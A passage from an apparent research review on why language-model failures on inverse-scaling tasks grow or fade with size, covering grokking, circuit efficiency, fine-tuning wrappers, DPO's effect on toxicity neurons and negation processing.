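Accuracy shows whether a model ranked the correct answer first, but not by how much. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured logits instead. They studied contextual entrainment, the tendency of a model to favour words that have appeared in its prompt. They placed a false claim ("The capital of Germany is Munich"), a related fact, an unrelated fact or a random word before an incomplete statement such as "The capital of Germany is". They measured how much each addition raised the logit of the wrong answer it contained.

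A false claim raised the false answer's logit by 9.69 in the smallest of seven Cerebras-GPT models (111 million parameters) and by 2.30 in the largest (13 billion). The effect of random words grew from 0.82 to 1.97 over the same range. The researchers fitted a power law, E = aNᵇ, where E is the effect and N the number of parameters. They found b = −0.33 for false claims and +0.22 for random words, so a tenfold increase in size roughly halves the first effect and multiplies the second by about 1.6. In Pythia models from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, the effect of false claims also shrank with size and the effect of random words also grew.

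Kukreja and colleagues interpret this as two tendencies that both strengthen with scale. One copies words from the prompt. The other filters out claims that conflict with what the model has learned, so it doesn't affect random words, which make no claim. This would be a form of override, because if copying gets stronger, as the results with random words suggest, something must increasingly oppose it when the context is a false claim.

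The argument assumes that the same mechanism copies both kinds of context, which the study did not test. The 2.30 is also a net effect, so it could reflect a strong pull that another computation mostly cancels or a weak pull that nothing opposes. Kukreja and colleagues state that they measured behaviour and did not analyse the circuits behind it.

About a third of the decline in the measured effect also comes from a rise in the baseline, which is the logit without any context. Kukreja and colleagues report no consistent trend in the wrong answers' baseline logits, but in their table those of the false answers rise from 3.65 in the smallest model to 6.19 in the largest. With the false claim present, the logit falls from 13.35 to 8.49.

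In the largest model, the false claim still cut the right answer's average lead over the false one by about half, from 2.10 logits to 1.03, though the right answer usually stayed ahead. A random word left the right answer more than eight logits ahead, so the larger models' greater tendency to copy such words seldom put that answer at risk.

False claims affected the smallest models most, so the curve has no U-shape and the study is only indirect evidence about the prize tasks. Resisting false claims may be related to some failures on those tasks. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models rely more on what they learned in training and less on the prompt. This helps them resist a falsehood in the prompt but hurts them on Redefine, where the model has to accept an unusual definition.

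### Following one network through training

Checkpoints let researchers draw a curve for a single network. *Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) tested eight Pythia models at eight points in training on ten of the prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. Accuracy fell during training, and fell faster in larger models, on both versions of TruthfulQA and on Hindsight Neglect, Memo Trap and Pattern Match Suppression. On Resisting Correction, only the largest model declined, after being among the best at earlier checkpoints.

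McKenzie and colleagues followed Anthropic models during training and found that accuracy on Hindsight Neglect, NeQA and Pattern Match Suppression fell at every model size. On Pattern Match Suppression, it dropped sharply at about one billion training tokens in all but the smallest model, which dropped later. The models may have learned to continue patterns around then, but the study did not examine their internals.

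Most of these curves show D taking over, not fading, which raises the question of what happens to T. A model that begins to correct sentences it once copied may have lost the ability to copy them, or it may still have that ability but be overridden by a stronger tendency. PaLM's results favour the second possibility. On Resisting Correction, adding a complete worked example to the prompt raised the 8B model's score from 73 to 91 per cent, so the model still had much of the ability.

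Recoveries within a single training run are rarer. In most of the Anthropic models, accuracy on Resisting Correction fell and then jumped at about one billion tokens, but in the largest model it fell again near the end of training. Neither study followed NeQA through both a decline and a recovery in one network. Doing so would let researchers observe what happens to D as the failure fades.

### Other reasons for a curve to turn

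Larger models are often newer, with different data and fine-tuning. Instruction tuning could account for some recoveries. McKenzie and colleagues found U-shaped scaling on NeQA in GPT-3 models that OpenAI had fine-tuned on highly rated answers, while the original GPT-3 models got worse with size. But the fine-tuned models, and Anthropic models tuned on human preferences, showed stronger inverse scaling on Resisting Correction than most others did, so tuning can also reinforce a failure.

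Zhang and colleagues' measure of negation rises sharply, from 51 to 95 per cent, between davinci and davinci-v2. These are successive releases, so the rise may not be due to size. The cause matters because fine-tuning starts from a network that already contains D. If a model recovers through fine-tuning, D is therefore more likely to still be in the weights than if the recovery appears in a larger model trained separately.

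Training data alone can change the shape of a scaling curve. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 models of several sizes on sentences followed by a judgement, such as "This does suggest it is good", and negated a small share of the judgements. When they negated 0.01 per cent, larger models did worse on negated sentences. At 0.1 per cent, performance fell and then rose with size, and at 1 per cent larger models did better throughout. Training for three passes over the data instead of one had a similar effect to negating more judgements. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training reduces the average error, so a model neglects rare negated sentences until it has learned the more common sentences. If so, an apparent threshold in model size may partly reflect how many negations the model has seen.

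Later models could also have learned the answers from their training data (contamination), because the contest's organisers published the winning datasets. This could affect GPT-4 and the 2025 models, but not the three larger PaLM models, which Google trained before the contest. A model that had memorised the right answers could still make the old mistake on new questions of the same kind.

Contamination could also make a failure worse. The contest's NeQA questions are negated versions of questions from OpenBookQA, a public dataset from 2018. A model that had memorised the original answers would have a stronger D and might do worse on the negated versions.

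### Which fates remain possible

The curves leave different possibilities open for different tasks. On NeQA, better models are also better at plain questions, so they probably still contain D, though they might compute the answers to those questions differently from mid-sized models. They could override D, switch it off when they detect a negation, or reuse its result. On Sig Figs and Hindsight Neglect, D is not a step towards the right answer, so reuse is less likely. A large model might override D, switch it off, or never have developed it.

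The errors behind these scores provide little help, because on a task with two options every wrong answer matches D's, whether or not D caused it. Sig Figs has a second wrong option, according to Michaelov and Bergen, so its errors could be more informative, but the published curves count only correct answers.

Even when a task has only two answer options, results for individual questions would help show whether a model overrides D or no longer has it. The 540B PaLM model got about 12 per cent of the Hindsight Neglect questions wrong. If it overrides D, its mistakes should be most common where the outcome is most striking, such as when a bad bet wins a large sum. If it has no D, they should be most common where the expected value is hardest to work out.

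## What theories of learning and scale predict

Without results for individual questions, theories of learning can also help narrow the possibilities. Training reduces a network's average error over all the training text, so whether D survives should depend on how much it reduces that error, how much of the network's resources it uses, and whether another computation can do the same job. One line of theory implies that larger models add T and keep D, while another implies that a computation can replace one that uses more resources.

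### What extra width adds

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, start from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's prediction error, or loss, to its size and training data:

L = L₀ + A/Nᵅ + B/nᵝ,

where N is the number of parameters, n is the number of training tokens, and the other terms on the right are constants. Unlimited data would remove the last term but not A/Nᵅ, so a small model would still make errors that a large one avoids. The formula may not hold in that limit, as the researchers acknowledge. They use it only to motivate a simpler model, in which they can prove what the larger network learns.

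The simpler model is a linear network that learns several tasks at once. A shared encoder compresses the input into a short list of numbers, whose length is the network's width. A separate decoder for each task turns the list into an answer. Each task depends on its own features, which are directions in the input. A feature's strength, λ, is the error the network makes on the task if it leaves the feature out. If the task comes up with frequency π, leaving the feature out adds πλ to the average error. Huang and colleagues call πλ the feature's utility and prove that the best network of a given width keeps the features with the highest utility.

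As a made-up example, suppose a common task has frequency 0.9 and features of strength 1, 0.25 and 0.11, and a rare task has frequency 0.1 and features of strength 1 and 0.25.

| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility | Smallest width that keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.9 × 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.9 × 0.25 | 0.225 | 2 |
| Rare task, first | 0.1 × 1 | 0.1 | 3 |
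| Common task, third | 0.9 × 0.11 | 0.099 | 4 |
| Rare task, second | 0.1 × 0.25 | 0.025 | 5 |

A network of width 2 learns only common-task features and nothing about the rare task. A network of width 3 learns the same features plus the first rare-task feature, which cuts the error on the rare task from 1.25 to 0.25. The error on the common task stays at 0.11. We can compare features across these separate networks because each feature is a direction in the input, not a position in a network.

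Making the rare task more frequent has a similar effect to widening the network. If the task made up 30 per cent of the data, a network of width 2 would keep the task's first feature, whereas at 1 per cent the network would need a width of 4. This fits the GPT-2 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, in which the share of negated judgements changed the shape of the scaling curve.

Huang and colleagues trained such networks on mixtures of 32 tasks, and the losses closely matched the predictions. Training for a million steps instead of 100,000 did not help narrow networks learn the tasks they had missed.

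### Why rare tasks survive training in wider networks

The theorem describes the best network but not how training reaches it when a task makes up as little as 0.25 per cent of the examples. The explanation that Huang and colleagues give is reduced interference. Each training step moves the weights along a gradient, the direction that reduces the current error fastest. They prove that the size of the common tasks' gradient on the encoder is at most

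2√(λ₁δ),

where λ₁ is the highest utility among the common-task features and δ is the part of the common tasks that the encoder does not yet capture, weighted by frequency. A wide network can make δ small. The common tasks then hardly change the encoder, and what it has learned from a rare example survives until the next one.

The smallest case is a network with a single hidden unit. A rare example turns the unit slightly towards the rare task, and each common example turns it partly back. After G common examples, about e^(−2ηG) of the original turn remains, where η is the size of a training step. With η = 0.01 and G = 100, about 14 per cent remains. With two units, each can specialise in one task.

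A further result is that a wider network can still lose a common feature to a rare one during training, if the rare feature has a higher utility than the weakest common feature in the network. In the example, a network of width 3 might first learn all three common-task features and then lose the third (utility 0.099) to the rare feature (utility 0.1). T could therefore displace a marginal part of D, but not its highest-utility features.

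### The same pattern in language models

Huang and colleagues also trained language models from the open OLMo family, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. They used up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text and mixed in two artificial tasks. For these tasks, they gave 100 random tokens hidden values from 0 to 99. In the comparison task, the model had to judge whether the first of two tokens had the lower value. In the addition task, it had to produce the token whose value was the sum of the two, with sums wrapping around to 0 after 99. The tasks appeared as often as about 1,000 times per training batch and as rarely as once every ten batches.

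When examples of a task were rare in training, only the larger models learned it. On addition, only larger models that saw enough examples learned to solve sums that were not in the training data. With 10 to 100 examples of the artificial task per batch, models that predicted ordinary text equally well had about the same loss on the task, regardless of size. With one example per batch, the smaller models' loss on the task levelled off while the larger models' loss kept falling.

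The researchers then looked for interference in the first-layer neurons most involved in the comparison task. They inserted 100 examples every 100 batches and measured the cosine similarity between the gradient from ordinary text and the direction that would most improve performance on the task. In the 20-million-parameter model, the similarity was 0.10, with a spread of 0.09, so ordinary text often moved these neurons along that direction. In the 1-billion-parameter model, the similarity was below 0.0001 on average, with a spread of 0.02.

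These results support the claim that larger models add rare skills. They are weaker evidence that the models keep everything else, because the researchers tracked internal features only for the new tasks, not for older skills. Support for the claim that common features stay comes mainly from the theorem and the linear networks.

If D is common and T is rare, the theory implies that a larger model keeps D and adds T. This seems to describe NeQA, since plain statements about beagles are presumably far more common than negated questions about them. But D can remain in the weights without affecting the answer. In the linear model, the experimenter chooses which task's decoder the network uses. The encoder computes all its features on every input, so D's features are present even when the input calls for T, but T's decoder gives them no weight. D therefore still runs and nothing overrides it,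 but its result goes unused.

A language model has one set of logits for both tasks and has to work out from the text which task to do. The theory leaves out this step, which is where a model would override D or switch it off. For the same reason, the theory cannot produce a U-shape. In its best networks, extra width never makes any task worse, whereas mid-sized language models got worse at T as they got better at D.

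### When both tasks share an answer

An older theory includes the missing competition. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) analyses a linear network with one hidden layer that learns the properties of living things. The network learns modes, each linking a group of items to a group of properties, and learns the strongest modes fastest. The network's prediction for any property is the sum of the modes' contributions.

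The items in their example are a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, and only the canary can fly. The first mode treats all four items alike, and since one in four can fly, it contributes 0.25 to the prediction that a salmon can fly. The second mode separates animals from plants and adds another 0.25, because half the animals can fly. The third separates birds from fish and contributes −0.5, which brings the prediction to zero. If the network learns the modes one at a time in this order, the prediction rises to 0.5 and then falls to zero, although none of the modes has weakened.

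This is the simplest form of override, because the generalisation from animals still contributes to the prediction for salmon but a later mode cancels it. Saxe and colleagues studied training time, not size, but their result suggests how a U-shape could arise as networks grow. A linear network can hold only as many modes as it has hidden units. If it holds the strongest ones, the false prediction is 0.25 at width 1, 0.5 at width 2 and zero at width 3. The error grows and then vanishes, although the width-3 network still contains the modes that produced it.

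Extending the theory to width is an inference that depends on the network being linear. A linear network cannot make one mode's contribution depend on whether another is present, so it can only correct the prediction by adding an opposing term. Transformers are nonlinear and can use one part of the input to prevent another part from triggering a computation. The theory is therefore stronger evidence that a U-shape can occur without D being removed than that large language models override D.

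### The case for removal

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, describe how training can remove a working circuit. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples and fails on new ones, then learns to solve the new ones after much more training. They explain it with two circuits that both give the right answers on the training data. One memorises the examples, and the other applies a general rule and takes longer to learn.

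Training often includes weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces large logits from small weights. Once the memorising circuit and the general one both answer the training examples correctly, shifting strength to the more efficient circuit lowers the penalty without increasing the error. The memorising circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it has to store each new example. The general circuit's efficiency does not depend on the number of examples, so it is the more efficient of the two once the training set is large enough.

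The theory doesn't always predict complete removal. Let P be the size of the weights that a circuit needs for a standard output, and w the strength that it has at the end of training. Let κ describe how quickly a circuit's output grows with its weights, so that doubling the weights multiplies the output by 2^κ. For circuits with identical outputs on the training data, Varma and colleagues prove that under standard weight decay:

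- if κ ≥ 2, every circuit less efficient than the best one ends with w = 0;
- if κ < 2, every circuit keeps some strength, with w proportional to P^(−2κ/(2−κ)).

In their simulation of grokking, κ is 1.2 and the memorising circuit needs weights twice as large as the general one. The exponent is then −3, so at the optimum the memorising circuit is an eighth as strong as the general one. With κ = 2, its strength would be zero. So even when a circuit needs clearly larger weights than its competitor, it may weaken without disappearing.

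Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) extended the theory to model size in *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*. They trained small transformers of different widths on modular addition, in which sums start again from zero after reaching a fixed number. Larger models could memorise more examples, but they also needed fewer examples before the general rule became more efficient than memorising. With 2,600 training examples, accuracy on new sums rose with model size, fell to zero at hidden sizes of 24 to 40, and then partly recovered. The dip disappeared with 4,000 or more examples.

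Huang, Hu and colleagues propose that the smallest models learn some of the general rule because they cannot memorise every example. Mid-sized models can memorise them all, and do so because it takes fewer resources than learning the rule. In larger models, the general rule begins to compete with memorising and eventually replaces it. On this account, performance follows a curve like the U-shape and recovers because the rule replaces memorising. However, the researchers inferred which circuit a model was using from its accuracy on new sums, without examining its internals. They also describe models near the turning point as mixtures of both circuits.

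### Whether D is redundant

Removal through efficiency requires two circuits that do the same job on the training data, but D and T give different answers to questions containing "not". D is also often right on ordinary text. In the worked example, deleting the common task's main feature would add 0.9 to the average error, while learning the rare task's main feature would reduce it by only 0.1.

Most of the distractors in the prize tasks are useful in this way. Famous quotes usually end in the familiar way, patterns usually continue, and symbols usually have their common meanings. Even judging a bet by its outcome helps a model predict what people write about bets. Training is therefore more likely to restrict where D affects the answer than to delete D.

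A second experiment by Huang, Hu and colleagues supports this argument. They trained models on both modular addition and a subtraction task with random answers, which the models could only memorise. These models learned the general rule for addition only when they were about 1,570 times larger than models that could learn it from addition alone. The researchers suggest that smaller models could not stop memorising because the subtraction task required it, and that only much larger ones had enough spare capacity to learn the general rule as well. This resembles a large model adding T while keeping a D it needs elsewhere, though again the only evidence is accuracy.

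Many distractors are also general rules, such as rounding to decimal places or continuing a pattern, so they don't take up more of the model's capacity with each new example, as memorising does. The argument for removal applies better to distractors that consist of stored answers, but a memorised quote is still useful wherever it appears unchanged.

Removal is more plausible if a single circuit can answer questions correctly with or without a "not", because D, the separate circuit for plain questions, would then be redundant and weight decay could eliminate it. But if the new circuit answers the plain question and reverses the result, as the formula for NeQA assumes, it still contains D. The case for D's absence therefore depends on whether the larger model has found a method that covers D's useful cases without containing D, and on whether that method needs smaller weights.

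Varma and colleagues expect efficiency to matter in realistic models, but note that it is harder to define when many circuits contribute to the output and none gets all the training data right. They also regard their explanation as incomplete because grokking occurs even without weight decay.

Efficiency may matter more to whether a model overrides D or switches it off. In the earlier two-answer illustration, the overriding model needed three times as much support for T as the model without D to get the same score. Larger logits generally require larger weights, so weight decay should favour switching D off if the mechanism for doing so adds less to the weight penalty than the extra support for T would.

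Interference could instead favor an override. To switch D off, training has to change when D runs, and frequent updates from ordinary text may undo that change if it makes D less reliable where D is needed. A separate computation that opposes D's answer leaves D unchanged, so it may be easier to learn. Training might then find an override first and replace it with a switch later, or never replace it. None of these theories settles which happens, because none models both the shared output and a network that can make D's activity depend on the input.

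## Training experiments: solutions removed and solutions hidden

Controlled experiments can test part of what these theories leave open. Researchers train a small network until it moves from one solution to another, then measure what remains of the first. Training removed the old solution in some cases but only hid it in others, where a small change to the network brought it back.

### Grokking: a memorised solution removed

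The clearest case of removal comes from grokking. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs for 40,000 passes through the data (epochs). It soon got all the training pairs right but failed on the others until about epoch 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent.

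By examining the weights, the researchers worked out the general rule that the network had learned. It treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by combining their rotations. For a frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/113, and the logit of a candidate answer c includes a term proportional to

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113).

The term is largest when c is the right answer, since 120 and 7 correspond to the same angle. With only one frequency, the closest wrong answers would reach 99.8 per cent of the maximum. The network used five frequencies, and adding their terms widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

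Nanda and colleagues knew the rule, so they could measure the two solutions separately throughout training. The rule depends on five frequencies, while the memorised solution should be spread over all frequencies. Restricted loss is the network's error when the researchers keep only those five frequencies in the logits, so it measures the rule alone. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples when the researchers remove those five, so it measures how well memorisation does without the rule.

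| Phase | Epochs | Rule alone | Memorisation alone | New sums |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Poor | Improves | Poor |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Starts to improve | Gets worse | Poor |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Keeps improving | Levels off | Improve suddenly |

During circuit formation, the rule was improving but the network still failed on new sums, so something else was outweighing it. Accuracy rose only during clean-up, when the total size of the weights fell sharply. The jump in accuracy therefore came with the removal of the old solution, well after the network had begun to learn the new one. An upturn on a scaling curve could be misleading in the same way, because a model might be able to do T at sizes where D still determines its answers.

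In the finished network, keeping only the five frequencies reduced the error by 70 per cent, so whatever remained outside them was slightly harmful. This is good evidence that the memorised solution no longer contributed to the answers, though a faint trace of it could remain in the weights. One could test this by checking whether the network memorises its old examples again faster than it memorises new ones.

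Without weight decay, the network memorised the examples and excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the general rule did not form. Weaker weight decay delayed the change. Both results fit the theory of circuit efficiency, since the rule needs smaller weights than memorising does. Dropout, which disables neurons at random during training, could also produce grokking, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not.

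The amount of data mattered too. When Nanda and colleagues trained networks on at least 60 per cent of the pairs, they generalised almost at once, without a long period of memorisation. A network can therefore lack an old solution because training removed it or because the network never relied on one.

The change can also be reversed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the efficiency theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule returns to memorising after further training on too small a dataset. This shows that training can rebuild a memorised solution, but it doesn't show that the original one had survived.

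### In-context learning that appears and fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, studied a case where the more flexible solution came first and then faded. They trained transformers on sequences of eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by one image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, and each character kept the same label throughout training. A model could therefore label the last image by copying the label from a matching example (in-context learning) or by remembering each character's label (in-weights learning).

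To find out which solution a model used, the researchers tested it on sequences with the characters 0 and 1 randomly relabelled, where only copying would work. Accuracy on this test rose and then declined, while the training loss continued to fall. Most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps, but an earlier study with the same settings had stopped at 500,000, before accuracy peaked.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, preserved the older solution (copying) at least for the length of the runs, the opposite of its effect in grokking. Copying still faded when the penalty was very strong. Singh and colleagues infer that copying needs smaller weights than remembering. If so, weight decay works against whichever solution needs larger weights, regardless of which came first.

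The first study did not establish what happened to the components behind copying. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer small enough to analyse. Each sequence contained two labelled images and one to label. A hybrid strategy eventually took over, in which the model remembered which label belonged to the character in each image but could produce that label only if it appeared somewhere in the prompt.

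One of their tests swapped the two labels in the prompt, so that copying gives the swapped label and the hybrid gives the one from training. Copying was stronger at first, then the two strategies were about equally strong, and finally the hybrid was stronger. Both were present between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, so a score of 50 per cent in that period meant that the model had learned two competing strategies rather than neither.

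The two strategies shared second-layer heads that copied a label from the prompt to the output. The change took place in the first layer, where heads that had attended to the previous token began attending to their own position. To check this, the researchers replaced the second layer of earlier checkpoints with the one from the end of training. This hardly changed the behaviour of checkpoints from after the initial stage of learning. When they froze the early part of the network, including the first layer, the shift from copying to the hybrid stopped.

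The second half of the old strategy became part of the hybrid, and the first half took on a different role. By the end, the model therefore no longer contained the complete copying circuit, though it still used many of the circuit's parts. If D and T overlap in this way in a large model, a search for D's individual components could find them even if D no longer exists as a whole.

A simplified model in the same paper shows how the two strategies could help and hinder each other. Let E₁ be the error of copying, which depends on parts a, b and c, and E₂ the error of the hybrid, which depends on d, b and c. The loss is

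L = (E₁ + μ)E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²,

where μ is a small handicap on copying and α is the strength of the competition. Because d has more values to learn than a, copying forms first. Even when E₁ is zero, the loss still contains μE₂, so training continues to improve d. Once E₂ reaches zero, the first term is zero whatever copying contributes, and the competition term pushes a towards zero. The shared parts b and c stay.

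If μ is zero, the model predicts that copying will last. The researchers tested this by making one example in the prompt identical to the image the transformer had to label, instead of another drawing of the same character. This made matching easier, so copying, the old solution, worked as well as the alternative. Copying persisted in the small network and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

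### Fine-tuning that leaves the old ability in place

Fine-tuning is usually shorter and gentler than the training in those experiments. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues asked whether fine-tuning deletes existing abilities. They trained small transformers on tasks involving artificial strings, such as counting how often a given letter appeared. They then fine-tuned the models to count only the letter b.

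In some of the fine-tuning data, b always appeared one more time than a, so a model could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. Models that had rarely practised counting b took this shortcut, and failed when the relation did not hold. They also seemed to have lost the ability to count a, but removing 5 to 15 neurons restored it and made the models worse at the new task.

Jain and colleagues call such a small addition a wrapper. In this case the model still ran the original computation, and the wrapper reused its result by changing it into a new answer. A linear probe could also recover the count of "a" from activations in the fine-tuned models. The neuron removals are stronger evidence because they changed the output.

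The result depended on how much fine-tuning changed the weights. Recovery was clearest when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was 100 times smaller than in pretraining, the model's original training. When the rate was only ten times smaller, the probe became less accurate in models that had relied on the shortcut. Another set of models, in which the researchers had written a counting program into the weights, kept attending to the original letter unless the learning rate was higher and the shortcut was unavailable.

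Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned models trained on short children's stories to stop writing plot twists. This is closer to removing an unwanted behaviour, because the old ability no longer helped with the new task. Probes still detected information about twists after fine-tuning, and the models soon relearned to write them.

*A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes the view that fine-tuning mainly draws out abilities from pretraining as dominant. Much of the support it cites concerns style. About a thousand examples can be enough to change how a model responds, and the changes are mostly to stylistic words. These findings are less informative about whether a model's old way of solving a problem survives fine-tuning.

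*HyperRepair* (2026) offers newer, indirect evidence. It attached a small extra network to fine-tuned models without changing their weights. On average, the repaired models regained 93.4 per cent of the original models' score on general tests and kept 99.5 per cent of their specialised performance. The lost abilities may therefore still have been in the fine-tuned models. But a second network, trained on repairs to other models, generated the extra network's weights, so the repair itself may have supplied some of the missing ability.

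### Preference training and toxicity

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found that a model kept an old ability after training but used it less often. They trained GPT-2 medium on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one text in each pair and penalises it for departing too far from the original model. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, an automated toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

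Before the DPO training, the researchers had identified vectors in the feed-forward blocks that promoted toxic words. Each vector has a trigger that determines how strongly it contributes for a given input. DPO barely changed these vectors or any other weights, and every set of parameters had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original. But many tiny changes in earlier layers together shifted the residual stream, which made the triggers respond less.

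In the terms used for D, preference training had partly switched the vectors off rather than relying on a later layer to cancel their full output. When Lee and colleagues changed a few weights to make the vectors easier to trigger, the score returned to 0.458. The score had stayed above zero after DPO, so the model still produced some toxic text without that change.

*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) shows that switching off some toxic vectors is only part of the explanation. In several pretrained models, the researchers changed only the toxic neurons, setting them to the activity they had after DPO. This reproduced 2.5 to 24 per cent of the reduction in toxicity, depending on the model. Most of the reduction therefore came from elsewhere, possibly from other components that oppose toxic words directly.

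Lee and colleagues found a change spread across many layers, whereas Jain and colleagues found small, localised wrappers. Lee and colleagues suggest that DPO's penalty for departing from the original model may explain the difference. If so, an experimenter looking for a single suppressor of D may find one after ordinary fine-tuning but miss the distributed equivalent after preference training.

### What fast relearning shows

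Jain and colleagues also tested how quickly a lost ability returns by training the models that had learned to count b to count a again. Models with enough earlier practice at counting b recovered within 100 to 1,000 steps, while those that had relied on the shortcut took about 3,000. A comparison model that had learned to count b but not a needed 4,500 steps and a higher learning rate, so the first group had a large advantage over it and the second a modest one.

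The story experiment had a stricter control, a model whose pretraining data contained no twists. One fine-tuning method reduced twists to 12 per cent of stories, the same rate as the control. The researchers then trained both models to write twists.

| Training steps | Fine-tuned to avoid twists | Never trained on twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75% | 81% |

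The fine-tuned model had an early lead, but the control caught up. Nearly all the percentages in the study match whole numbers of stories out of 16, so the samples may have been small. The training loss gives firmer support. It fell within 30 to 300 steps in the fine-tuned models and never got as low in the controls. Other fine-tuning methods had left twists in 31 to 69 per cent of stories, so the quick return of twists in those models is weak evidence about recovery from a complete loss.

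*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) applied a similar test to 9-billion-parameter models that lost much of their written reasoning after later fine-tuning. Its researchers decided in advance to count the reasoning as suppressed rather than erased if three-quarters of the gap closed within five training updates. They concluded that it was suppressed, and twenty updates closed 97 to 98 per cent of the gap. Nudging the models without retraining them recovered only 41 per cent of the extra loss after instruction tuning and 6.5 per cent after training on answers alone.

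Setting the threshold in advance makes it harder to adjust the conclusion to fit the result. But even the base model stopped using reasoning after instruction tuning, so the ability to reason did not come only from the training that the later stage had undone. Some of the rapid recovery may have relied on the original pretraining.

Singh and colleagues' 2025 study of in-context learning gives a stronger reason for caution. They trained networks on a task that only copying could solve, and networks that started from scratch learned very slowly. A new network learned to copy quickly when the researchers gave it the second layer of a network in which copying had faded and kept that layer frozen, even though they did not supply the first half of the old circuit.

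They then repeated the test with second layers from a network trained only on data that copying could not solve. Layers taken after about 10 million to 32 million training sequences also made copying quick to learn, but layers from earlier or later in that run did not. The network had therefore formed a part useful for copying while learning another strategy.

Fast relearning is therefore evidence that something helpful remains, but not that the old computation is intact. This matters for D and T, since the two tasks often overlap. A large model might quickly learn to answer "dog" to a negated question because it knows what a beagle is, even if it had never made that mistake. A proper control would be a model that has the same knowledge but never made the mistake. Slow relearning isn't conclusive either, since adapting a shared component to the new task can make that component useless for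 the old one.

### Why some solutions go and others stay

The experiments differ in the length of training, in what worked against the old solution and in whether that solution was still useful.

| Old solution | Use during later training | Later training | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised sums | Redundant once the rule works | Thousands of epochs with weight decay | No longer helps the answers |
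| Copying a label from the prompt | Slightly worse than the alternative | Millions of sequences | Circuit broken up, second half reused |
| Counting a | Supplies the new answer through a shortcut | 10,000 steps at a low learning rate | Reused |
| Writing plot twists | Unwanted | Fine-tuning at a low learning rate | Easier to relearn than to learn |
| Producing toxic text | Unwanted | About 6,000 pairs, with a penalty for large changes | Some components remain but run less |

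Long training alone is not enough to remove an old solution. Copying lasted when it worked as well as the hybrid, and the memorised sums lasted when there was no weight decay. An old solution can also survive a short period of fine-tuning without being useful, because training may stop once the behaviour has changed, before anything has removed the components the model no longer uses.

Large language models are also pretrained for a long time, but D is seldom redundant in them the way the memorised sums and copied labels were. The grokking result is therefore a poor guide to whether training would delete D. It is more relevant to a narrow mistake that is not useful anywhere else.

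The fine-tuning results apply most directly to models that recover after further training, as some models in the GPT-3 family may have done on negated questions. They are less relevant to a large model trained separately, because it can contain D only if it learned D during its own training.

The main gap in the evidence is that each of these experiments follows one network through training, whereas the distractor-task account compares networks of different sizes. A large network might learn D early and then go through a change like those described above. It might also learn T so early that D never controls its answers, as the networks with plenty of examples learned modular addition without first relying on memorisation.

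The 2023 study of in-context learning did vary network size. Singh and colleagues found that depth had no consistent effect on how fast copying faded, but that in wider networks copying reached a higher peak and faded more slowly. Because extra width did not consistently help networks learn to copy when copying was the only option, the researchers think it reduced the competition between copying and remembering. If so, a wider network has more room to keep an old solution beside a new one. But the study compared how long copying lasts within each network, and both copying and remembering gave the right answer on the training data.

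## Competing computations inside a single model

The training experiments used networks and tasks simple enough for researchers to watch one solution take over from another. In larger language models, researchers have looked for both the intended task, T, and the distractor task, D, within a single run. The most detailed work is on negation, where D, as in NeQA, is to answer as if the "not" were missing.

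### Negation that affects the model but not the answer

*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested six pretrained models of about 7 billion parameters, none instruction-tuned. It used 648 pairs of prompts, such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and the same sentence with "indeed" instead of "not". Each pair had two candidate answers, such as "dog" and "frog". A model was correct on a prompt if it gave the higher logit to the answer that fitted.

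All six models were correct on more than 90 per cent of the positive prompts but on only 45 to 58 per cent of the negated ones. Averaging over several suitable answers instead of using one raised accuracy on the negated prompts only to 53 to 64 per cent. In at least 95 per cent of pairs, the word "not" still moved the model's preference towards the right answer, an effect that Zhou and colleagues call sensitivity to negation.

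The two measures can differ so much because sensitivity is easier to achieve. Let g be the logit of "dog" minus the logit of "frog". A model is correct on the negated prompt if g is above zero, but it is sensitive as long as g is higher with "not" than with "indeed". If g is −4 with "indeed" and −1 with "not", the model is sensitive but still answers "frog".

A tiny shift counts as much as a large one, so high sensitivity is weak evidence that a model processes negation well. Some of the shift may also come from "indeed", which could make "frog" more likely in the positive prompt. But the result rules out the simplest explanation for these failures, that "not" has no effect on the model.

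### From "not gas" to "solid"

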